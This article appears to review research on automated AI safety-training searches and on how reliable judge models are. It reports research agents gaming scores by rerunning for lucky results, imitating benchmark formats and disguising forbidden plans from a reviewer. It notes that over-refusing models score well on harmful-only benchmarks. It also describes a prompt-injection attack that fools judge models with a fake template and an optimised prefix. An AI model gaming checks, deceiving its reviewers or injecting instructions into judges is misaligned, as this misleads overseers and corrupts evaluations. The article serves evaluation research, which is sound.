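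The objective therefore mattered much more than the data. This fits Li's ranking, since going from fine-tuning to self-distillation changes the type of training and not just the shape of a loss. Each condition was run only once, and elsewhere in the study repeat runs of one condition differed by more than six to nine points. The 22-point gap is probably too large to be explained by such variation, but the researchers measured it only on the search benchmarks.

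### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

For every failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The agents never learned its name, and the operating system blocked access to its data. In all ten cases, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers chose that method without looking at its score on the hidden benchmark, so selection inflation can't explain the result.

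However, the comparison was with the model before any new training, which is a low bar. A search's winner has to beat an existing fix to show that the search is worthwhile, as DiscoPOP had to beat DPO. The held-out results include no such baseline, so they establish that the winning methods reduce the failures, but not that 150 rounds of search produced anything better than a well-known method.

The hidden tests also varied in difficulty. Chen and colleagues required each test to involve the same mechanism as the search benchmarks but use different material. They considered lying under pressure and lying on instruction to be different faults, so a fix for the first didn't have to work on the second. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden material was another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising. Those two tests can detect overfitting to particular scenarios, but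 not to the benchmark's format or scoring.

The audits changed the conditions more. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The scenarios were new and did not follow the format of any benchmark.

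Before running these audits, the researchers chose the leading method with the highest held-out score for each failure. They describe the held-out benchmark as a validation set for this choice and Petri, which played no part in it, as the test. The chosen methods made the models safer on almost every failure and conversation length. The agents, the auditor and the judge were all Claude models, so the audits might miss the same problems that the methods miss.

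The researchers then applied the chosen methods to larger models, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted in all ten cases. They transferred each method as a program, which generated fresh training data from the new model and trained it from scratch. In four cases the new model also came from a different family. This is a harder test than giving the same trained model new questions, and the results are strong evidence that the methods don't depend on one particular model. But the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters, and the April study shows why success at that size doesn't guarantee success in production.

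### What happens with only one search benchmark

Chen and colleagues credit much of this transfer to having several search benchmarks. To test this, they had a team of agents work on prompt injection with scores from only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The researchers then retrained the winning method from its code and tested it on the full set of benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Seen in this search? | Headroom closed (%) |
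|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9 |
| Tensor Trust, extraction attacks | No | −11.9 |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking attacks | No | 2.0 |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4 |

The method did very well on the benchmark that guided the search, but it made the model slightly worse at resisting one kind of unseen attack and hardly changed its response to another. The 70.9 per cent comes from a retrained model, so a lucky seed is unlikely to explain it. The gain was clearly specific to the search benchmark, at least with respect to Tensor Trust.

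Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method is specific to one benchmark's surface features. Their discussion omits the InjecAgent result, which appears only in their chart. On InjecAgent, the method closed almost as much headroom as on the benchmark it was built for. The main experiment used InjecAgent as its only held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so this method would have passed that test despite failing on two of three unseen ones. Success on InjecAgent is therefore weak evidence that the main experiment's winning method resists prompt injection in general, and the Petri audit is more informative.

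The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks at a larger scale. A team of eight agents worked with each of three benchmarks, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. Together, the teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed checks on general ability and on refusing harmless requests. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, with the median agent's best method closing 69.3 per cent of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2 per cent on JailbreakBench and 79.2 per cent on StrongREJECT.

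Almost none of this carried over. For each team's winner, one of three unseen scores rose and the other two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

That average mixes two kinds of score. Two of the three measure resistance to jailbreaks, and the third is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. A method that made a model refuse more often could improve the first two and worsen the third, and the average would hide both changes. But the winners didn't simply trade helpfulness for resistance, because two of the three scores fell for every winner, so at least one unseen jailbreak score must have fallen each time.

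Some rejected methods did make that trade. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check on harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the headroom, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that passed. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. One rejected model answered only 6 per cent of harmless prompts, well below the required 58 per cent. A model that refuses everything scores highly on a benchmark of only harmful requests, and a search will find such a model unless something else rules it out.

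### Can an agent overfit questions it never sees?

In Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiments, the agents had no access to test questions but still produced methods that worked on one benchmark and not on others. This contradicts their description of their safeguards, which says that an agent "never sees benchmark test examples, so it cannot overfit a benchmark".

Adaptive reuse requires only scores, and the agents received one for every search benchmark after each attempt. Their instructions also named each search benchmark, described what it measured and how, gave the model's current score and hinted at how to raise it. The benchmarks are public and the agents could search the web, so they could learn a benchmark's typical format without seeing the private questions used for scoring.

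Chen and colleagues also make a weaker version of the claim, which is much easier to defend. They say that the hidden benchmark, the geometric mean, the capability check and the other safeguards together make it hard to improve scores on held-out data without a real change in behaviour. The main results are consistent with this.

It is less clear how much the number of search benchmarks contributed. On prompt injection, the main search improved Tensor Trust scores and the single-benchmark search didn't, but the main search had targeted Tensor Trust, so that improvement isn't transfer. Neither search used InjecAgent, and the winners of both improved on it. The jailbreak experiment is stronger evidence that more search benchmarks help. The main search used HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and its winner improved on the unseen StrongREJECT, while no single-benchmark winner improved consistently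 on unseen tests.

Goldie and colleagues also got better results on hidden datasets after tuning on more tasks. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of search benchmarks from one to five, keep the number of attempts the same, and test every winner on the same unseen set. Until someone runs that experiment, Chen and colleagues' advice to use as many benchmarks as possible is sensible, because they found no way to predict which single benchmark would generalise.

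### Do the highest-scoring methods do best in audits?

The main audits covered only the winning methods. To see whether search scores predicted audit results, Chen and colleagues ranked all valid methods for two failures and audited four methods from each ranking, using 100 three-turn conversations per method.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Original model | 1st percentile | 10th percentile | Around the median | Winner |
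|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Among methods up to the median search score, a higher score went with a much safer model. Above the median, the deception score didn't improve, and the difference between 5.4 and 5.7 is well within the uncertainty of about 0.6 on each. On prompt injection, the median method improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. A method at the bottom of the deception ranking had a small positive search score but made the model significantly worse than it was before training.

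Chen and colleagues offer three explanations and don't choose between them. Above some level, higher scores on the search benchmarks may no longer correspond to anything the audits measure. The small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Or the audit gain may be proportional to the logarithm of the search score, so that going from 40 to 80 per cent of headroom closed improves audit results only as much as going from 5 to 10. In that case, higher search scores would still improve audit results, but slowly.

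On prompt injection, the winner scored 2.1, close to the lowest possible score of 1, so there was little room to improve. That can't explain the deception result, where the winner still scored 5.7.

A fourth possibility is selection inflation, where the winning method scored highest partly by chance. The agents working on one failure mostly settled on one type of training and produced variations of it. If the better variations are about equally good, an audit would show no advantage for the winner. The researchers could test this with few resources by retraining the methods in the top half with new seeds, scoring them on new questions from the same benchmarks, and checking whether they ranked in the same order.

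A separate experiment also casts doubt on using search scores to choose between top-scoring methods. Chen and colleagues reran two searches, letting agents train only methods that a judge model considered surprising. For sycophancy, this raised the best search score from 23 to 34 per cent, but the new winner did worse in audits than the old one and barely better than the original model. For power seeking, the old and new winners had the same search score, 41 per cent, but the new one was far safer.

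### When the audit becomes the target

Petri was a fair test in the main experiment because the agents weren't optimising for it. In three other runs the agents did optimise for Petri, so their Petri scores don't show whether the fixes carry over to new tests.

Two of the runs used larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to improve its Petri ratings on ten safety measures at once. The average rating, where lower is better, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. All ten measures improved on both models, so fixing one failure didn't require making another worse.

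Improving the score often made the model less helpful. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt scored 48.0 overall but refused too many harmless requests, and the best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6. Both winners barely passed the refusal check. A model passed if its refusal rating was not clearly above the original model's, and with hundreds of attempts, a few that do refuse more will pass because their measured rating happened to be low. Selecting the best attempt can therefore make the winner look better than it is on the refusal check as well as on the score.

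In the third run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic says this nearly matches its production models.

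The comparison favours the search because the 65 per cent is the best of more than 50 results on the audit that guided the work, while the released model was presumably trained with many other aims and not selected for its score on this audit. Chen and colleagues caution that the result concerns only the ten failures, not alignment overall. They report no score for the new model on a test outside the audit, so it is unknown how much of the 65 per cent would carry over.

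### What the checks could miss

A method can make a model look safer by damaging it in some other way, so Chen and colleagues tested every model on general knowledge (300 questions), school maths (200) and following precise instructions (200). They rejected a method if its model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's.

This is a lenient rule. For a model that gets 70 per cent of 200 questions right, the interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 12.7 points. Chen and colleagues likewise estimate that the check misses drops of up to 11 to 13 points. An ordinary significance test of the difference would have detected a drop of about 9 points.

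The reported methods used that tolerance. Instruction-following got worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and maths fell by 10 points for the reward-hacking fix. Chen and colleagues note that each of these drops is within its confidence interval. Some of the ten cases share a starting model, and therefore a baseline measurement, so they are not fully independent. Even so, ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but it would be more accurate to say that they avoided a collapse in capabilities.

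A search also makes a lenient check more harmful. If a small loss of instruction-following raises the safety score, the methods that lose as much of it as the check allows will tend to rank highest.

The search scores are too high by some unknown amount. For most failures, the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods, and among 150 equally good methods the top score would be about 2.65σ too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they compare the winners with proposals from 28 human researchers. Those researchers submitted at most seven ideas per failure and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, so the comparison would be uneven even without this bias.

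Anthropic reports that repeat searches on deception closed 85 per cent of the headroom on average, close to the 82 per cent in the main run. This shows that the search reliably reaches about that score. The average is still inflated, however, because it is calculated from the highest score in each repeat.

Some agents understood that scores depended partly on luck and tried to exploit this. A monitor based on Claude models read the records of all 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 as cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same model again in the hope of a better score, and one of these repeats reached the top three on its leaderboard. In 10, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported method.

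Cheating of the kind that the monitor can recognise had little effect on the results, at 2.4 per cent. But an agent can get the same benefit without breaking any rules. If it submits ten slight variations of a good method, it gets ten more chances at a lucky score. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, but no outside group seems to have published a replication of either.

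## How far does a judge model's win rate agree with human judgement?

Judge models supplied most of the chat scores in the searches described so far. The usual defence of them is that they agree with people. Agreement can mean that a judge picks the same answer as a person on a given prompt, or that it ranks a set of models in the same order as people do. Even perfect agreement would not make a score a valid measure of the quality the developer cares about, because the judge and the people could both prefer a flattering answer to an honest one.

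A judge can also rank models well but fail at the comparison needed in a search for objectives. These are hypothetical win rates for six models against the same reference answers.

| Model | Win rate according to people (%) | Win rate according to the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 |
| B | 25 | 23 |
| C | 40 | 42 |
| D | 50 | 53 |
| E | 52 | 50 |
| F | 80 | 79 |

The judge's win rate is never more than 3 points from the human one. The judge orders 14 of the 15 possible pairs correctly, and its rank correlation with people is 0.94. The pair it gets wrong is D and E, which are 2 points apart. That mistake would hardly matter on a public leaderboard, but it matters in a search, where most candidates are about as close together as D and E.

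### Agreement on single answers

The best-known agreement figures come from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85 per cent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, these figures fall to 66 and 63 per cent.

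Excluding ties removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and people. These were presumably the closest ones, since the researchers also counted a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the order of the answers. Even among the remaining comparisons, agreement ranged from about 70 per cent for models with similar win rates to nearly 100 per cent for models with very different ones. The lower end of that range is more relevant to candidates from a single search.

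Newer judges can still disagree with people often. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chat answers in 68.34 per cent of cases. By contrast, in *GuessArena* (2025), a guessing-game benchmark, the older GPT-4o matched human labels on 92.33 per cent of 1,200 items. The datasets differ too much to compare the judges directly, but agreement clearly depends heavily on the task. People often disagree about which of two chat answers is better, so no judge can agree with all of them.

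Percentage agreement can also be high when a judge ignores the content of the answers. In the data used to test GPT-5.2, people preferred one model in about 76 per cent of its 5,360 comparisons. A rule that always picked that model would agree with people on about 76 per cent of those comparisons.

Scott's π corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

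Chance agreement is calculated by averaging the two raters' shares for each verdict, squaring the averages and adding them up. In the example, people choose the popular model 76 per cent of the time and the rule chooses it every time, so the averages are 0.88 and 0.12. Chance agreement is 0.88² + 0.12², or 0.79, which gives the rule a π of −0.14. If both verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, so GPT-4's 85 per cent agreement becomes a π of 0.70 and GPT-5.2's 68.34 per cent becomes 0.37.

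In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested how much correcting for chance agreement matters on a task where people rarely disagree. Thirteen judges, two of them simple text-matching programs, marked nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Individual people had an average π of 0.96 with the majority human verdict, while the best judge had a π of 0.88. Llama 3 8B agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time but had a π of only 0.59. Judges with a π above 0.80 gave models scores within 5 points of those people gave, but some judges with more than 90 per cent agreement gave scores that were off by over 10 points.

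### From single answers to rankings

A judge can agree poorly with humans on single answers and still rank models well. One of the text-matching programs that Thakur and colleagues tested checks only whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response. Its π was 0.64, yet its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, about as well as GPT-4 Turbo's. A judge that is too strict still ranks models correctly if it is equally strict with all of them. The nine models also ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, so the order was fairly easy to find.

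A short formula shows when the order survives. Suppose a judge recognises a true win with probability q₁ and a true loss with probability q₀. If the true win rate is w, the judge will on average report

p = w·q₁ + (1 − w)(1 − q₀)

If a judge model correctly identifies 80 per cent of wins and 80 per cent of losses, a true win rate of 30 per cent becomes 38 per cent, and one of 70 per cent becomes 62 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that such a judge overstates win rates below a threshold, here 50 per cent, and understates those above it. The gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the better model is still ahead.

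A judge's win rates reliably rank two models in the right order only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake for both. Take two candidates with true win rates of 50 and 52 per cent. If the judge correctly identifies 80 per cent of wins and 80 per cent of losses for both, their measured win rates are 50 and 51.2 per cent. But suppose the weaker candidate writes in a style the judge overrates, so that the judge identifies only 75 per cent of its losses. Its measured win rate then rises to 52.5 per cent, above the better candidate's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore treats comparing two models as more fragile than scoring one.

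### Order, length, style and family

Many judges favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with pairs of similar answers from the same model. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65 per cent of the time, and an early version of Claude only 23.8 per cent. The test was deliberately hard, and even people sometimes couldn't tell the answers apart. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32.0 per cent of a small model's verdicts and 11.7 to 14.7 per cent of those from much stronger judges. AlpacaEval randomises the order and Arena-Hard judges each pair in both orders, so this bias shouldn't favour either candidate on average, but it still adds noise.

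Length bias is more dangerous for a search, because a new loss can change how much a model writes. Zheng and colleagues padded answers containing a numbered list with a reworded copy of the list that added no new information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded answer in 91.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.7 per cent for GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9 per cent when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 64.3 per cent when they asked it to be detailed. In the 2026 tests, harmless padding produced a verbosity-bias score of 0.547 for the small judge and about 0.13 for the stronger ones.

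Judges respond to style as well. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve biases, with higher scores for judges that were more susceptible. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.0 for length, 41.1 for attractive presentation, 35.3 for an assertive tone and 28.2 for appeals to authority. Stronger judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several of them.

Some judges also appear to favour their own answers. Compared with people, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher and the early Claude gave itself one 25 per cent higher, though Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to establish a general bias. Dubois and colleagues later had three models judge the same AlpacaEval answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7 per cent. But Mistral Large also scored three other models about 7 points higher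 on average than GPT-4 Turbo did, so only roughly 6 points of the 12.8-point gap reflect favour towards itself. The same calculation for Claude 3 Opus gives 8 or 9 points. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order, because the gaps between the models were larger than these biases.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model it descends from or one that descends from it, or from another model in the same family. Developers often use a strong model to write or rank their training data, so this bias is easy to introduce by accident, and it is harder to detect than the others. If all the candidates in a search are trained on the same data, they may all benefit, but not necessarily equally. A loss that makes a model imitate the preferred answers more closely could also make it pick up more of the data generator's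 style, which would raise its score.

### Consistency and accuracy

A judge model's verdict can depend on whether it scores answers individually or compares them in pairs. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard questions out of five, then compare the same answers in pairs. GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its own pairwise choices in 27.95 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B's did in 23.32 per cent.

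Some of these conflicts were ties rather than reversals. The judge gave two answers equal marks but still picked a winner, and a five-point scale produces many equal marks. The researchers therefore switched to a 100-point scale and averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The conflict rate fell to 14.89 per cent for Llama but only to 22.60 per cent for GPT-4o.

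GPT-4o's pairwise choices also conflicted with each other. In 24.33 per cent of sets of five answers, GPT-4o either preferred A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, or called A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. One candidate can therefore have a higher win rate than another against AlpacaEval's reference answers and still lose to it head to head. The seven losses from the DiscoPOP search may have ranked so differently on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval partly because MT-Bench uses marks and AlpacaEval uses comparisons.

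A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 per cent of answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3 per cent. But their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, and Llama's scores were on average 23 points too high, out of 100. The two judges correlated better with each other, at 0.531. The study is small, and all the answers came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, so stronger judges would probably do better on better answers. It still shows why repeating a judge or checking it against a similar one is no substitute for human ratings.

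Combining several judges has the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that a jury of models voting by majority gave little benefit, because the jurors tended to make the same mistakes. In its statistical model, five judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote if their errors are independent, but only 82 per cent if their votes have a correlation of 0.5.

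### How length control works

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval is an attempt to remove one bias after the judge has given its verdicts. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference for model m over the baseline b on instruction x:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The first term is the general difference between the models. In the second term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently.

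Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They then hold those values fixed and fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, turn the remaining log-odds into a probability for each instruction, and average the 805 probabilities.

Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.2, φ_m is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the predicted win rate is 60 per cent. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to 45 per cent, so the model loses to the baseline.

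The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). A correlation of 0.98 is also less reassuring for a search than it sounds, because a benchmark could swap every neighbouring pair of models (second ahead of first, fourth ahead of third, and so on) and still have a correlation of 0.996.

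Dubois and colleagues tested the correction more directly by asking models for concise, normal and detailed answers. The table gives the lowest and highest of each model's three win rates.

| Model | Raw win rate, lowest to highest (%) | Raw range (points) | Length-controlled win rate, lowest to highest (%) | Length-controlled range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 to 51.6 | 9.7 |
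| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 to 23.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 to 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 to 30.3 | 12.1 |

The correction removed most of the variation for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but the range in percentage points hardly shrank for the other two models. Dubois and colleagues report a large average improvement because they measure variation relative to each model's win rate, and the correction raised these two models' win rates considerably. But someone comparing two losses looks at the difference in points, and 12 points is more than the gain claimed for most new losses. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

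Longer answers may win because the judge is biased towards length or because they are more helpful, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Any correction must therefore assume something about how length relates to quality. The paper suggests testing that assumption with a few trusted labels, or showing the judge the same content in different presentations.

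The correction also leaves every bias other than length in place, including any preference for lists or for models from the judge's own family, and it creates a small loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a win rate of 3.7 per cent before length control and 25.9 per cent after it. They added a penalty that keeps φ_m small, which lowered the manipulated score to 12.2 per cent without noticeably affecting the scores of ordinary models.

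### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels on a small sample can correct a judge without anyone having to name its biases. The method, prediction-powered inference, measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled prompts and subtracts the difference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is

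ŵ = p̂ − (1/h) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

Here p̂ is the judge's win rate on n prompts without human labels, and h is the number of other prompts with human labels. On labelled prompt j, Ŷ_j is the judge's verdict and Y_j is the human verdict, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

Suppose a judge gives a new model a win rate of 56 per cent on 805 prompts. On another 100 prompts, the judge picks the new model 58 times and people pick it 52 times. Subtracting this 6-point difference gives a corrected win rate of 50 per cent, which is no advantage.

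The corrected estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, but it isn't necessarily precise. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − w)²]/h

where d is the share of prompts on which the judge and people disagree. In the example, say they disagree on 22 of the 100 prompts. The standard error is then 4.97 points. The 100 human labels alone, with no judge at all, would have given 5.00. A judge that agrees with people 78 per cent of the time has added almost nothing.

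A refinement gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. The best weight in this example is about one half, which moves the estimate to 51 per cent and lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. About 139 human labels would give the same precision, so the judge's 905 verdicts are worth 39 extra labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends this version because, with enough data, it never does worse than human labels alone. It can do worse with very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15. Without any correction, ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores produced false positives.

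Another approach is to estimate q₀ and q₁ from the human labels and solve the earlier formula for w. This takes many more labels when the judge is less accurate. By the rule in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a handful is enough to reduce the bias if the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both wins and losses, but it takes around 110 if it is right only 55 per cent of the time.

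When a judge predicts individual human verdicts poorly, correcting its average score helps little. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI output. The best judge explained only 8.5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Calibration brought its average bias down to almost zero, but so did ignoring the judge and predicting the same value for every item. Even when its scores are given the best weight, such a judge can reduce the standard error of an estimate based on human ratings by at most 4.3 per cent.

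Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and a model is right 90 times in 100. A judge that is no more accurate makes at least 10 mistakes. Its verdicts are most useful if it rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and even unlimited verdicts from this judge reduce the number of human labels needed by only 44 per cent. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved even less than the theory allows.

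Most of the searches in the earlier sections trained small models and used much stronger judges, so this limit doesn't strictly apply to them. But low agreement on preferences has a similar effect. If wins and losses are equally common and the judge errs equally often on both, the largest share of human labels it can save is (2a − 1)², where a is its rate of agreement with people. That share is 49 per cent at 85 per cent agreement, and 13 per cent at GPT-5.2's 68.34 per cent.

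Comparing a new loss with DPO fairly during a search also requires human labels on answers from both models. A correction estimated on DPO's answers may be wrong for the new loss if it has changed the model's style, which is when a correction is most needed.

### What a win rate leaves out

Even a perfectly corrected win rate measures only which answer people prefer, which is an incomplete measure of alignment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their work focuses on helpfulness, largely neglects honesty and harmlessness, and combines accuracy, relevance and creativity in one number. A loss that made answers more engaging but less accurate could produce the same win rate as one that did the reverse.

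This affects honesty most, because a false answer can be as pleasant to read as a true one. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including some on problems it could solve itself. The failures fell to 3 when they had it solve each problem first and showed it that solution. Dubois and colleagues warn that human visitors to Chatbot Arena may also judge by surface features instead of facts, so a benchmark that reproduces the Arena ranking may reproduce that weakness.

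AlpacaEval's instructions resemble ordinary requests to a chat model, so a win rate on them provides little evidence about how a model responds to someone planning a crime. Judges can assess harmful compliance, but this requires different test prompts and a different question to the judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 chat models as judges on 534 items, covering harmful and illegal content, successful jailbreaks and factual errors. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human labels. However, one person wrote all of those labels, so the results don't show how far people would agree with each other. Three of OpenAI's reasoning models had to be excluded because content filters blocked the material they were meant to judge.

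Some failures appear only in longer conversations. A model may give a correct answer and then abandon it after the user objects three times, as in the sycophancy tests that Anthropic's automated researchers worked on. AlpacaEval has one turn and MT-Bench has two, so neither can detect this. Longer conversations are also harder to grade. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation, cites evidence that a judge's reliability can drift over the rounds of an adversarial conversation, so a judge that agrees well with people at the start may agree with them less later on.

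## What happens to a judge's scores when models are chosen to please it?

Researchers usually check a judge model on ordinary answers, but a search keeps the answers that the judge scores highest. The judge is wrong about these more often than about ordinary answers.

Suppose a judge scores answers correctly except for one in a thousand, which is worthless but gets the top score. Someone who checks the judge on 500 random answers has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. But someone who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest has a 63 per cent chance of keeping a worthless one. With only 10 answers, the chance is 1 per cent. The judge is therefore reliable enough to choose among 10 answers but not among 1,000.

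Something similar happens with whole models. Suppose the models used to validate a benchmark have true win rates with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge's bias for or against each model has a standard deviation of 2 points. The judge's scores then correlate with the true win rates at 0.98. If the candidates in a search have true win rates with a standard deviation of only 1 point, but vary in style as much as before, the standard deviation of the bias is still 2 points. The correlation falls to 0.45, and on average four fifths of the winner's lead is bias. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one for noise, except that bias repeats on new prompts and seeds.

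LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, validated Arena-Hard on 20 well-known models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 89.1 per cent agreement with the human ranking. The benchmark was new, so the developers of those models can hardly have tuned them for it. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval did not correct for length and style at first because people showed similar biases in the data the researchers had analysed. The problem with those biases became clear after AlpacaEval became a leaderboard.

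### A constant answer that wins

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how wrong a judge can be about an answer chosen for its score. They used "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the prompt. The researchers could query the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but could not see the benchmarks' prompts.

They first tried boasts, such as claiming that the answer met every criterion for accuracy and relevance. These won less than 1 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval.

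They then exploited the fixed template into which AlpacaEval pastes the prompt and both answers for its judge. The null model's text imitates that template. It contains an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake prompt ("Output nothing") and two empty answers. The judge mistakes the empty answers for the real ones, finds them equal, and defaults to its tendency to pick the first, which is labelled as the null model's. The text also works when AlpacaEval shows the two answers in the other order.

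To strengthen the null model's response, the researchers added a meaningless prefix and refined it by random search, changing a few tokens at a time and keeping changes that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. For AlpacaEval, the search took 384 steps and used ten prompts from a public dataset.

| | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
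|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake template only | 76.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Fake template with prefix | 86.5 | 76.9 | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model at the time | 57.5 | 51.3 | 82.6 | 8.96 |

The null model's MT-Bench scores cover only the first turn. On AlpacaEval, length control made the cheating more effective because the constant text is short.

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers can therefore still fail almost completely on answers chosen to please it. Llama 3 70B is the clearest example. On AlpacaEval's human-labelled data, it matched the majority verdict 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 for GPT-4 and 65.7 for an individual person. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the null model won only 0.4 per cent of the time after length control when it used the fake template alone, but 95.1 per cent when it added a prefix from a longer random search.

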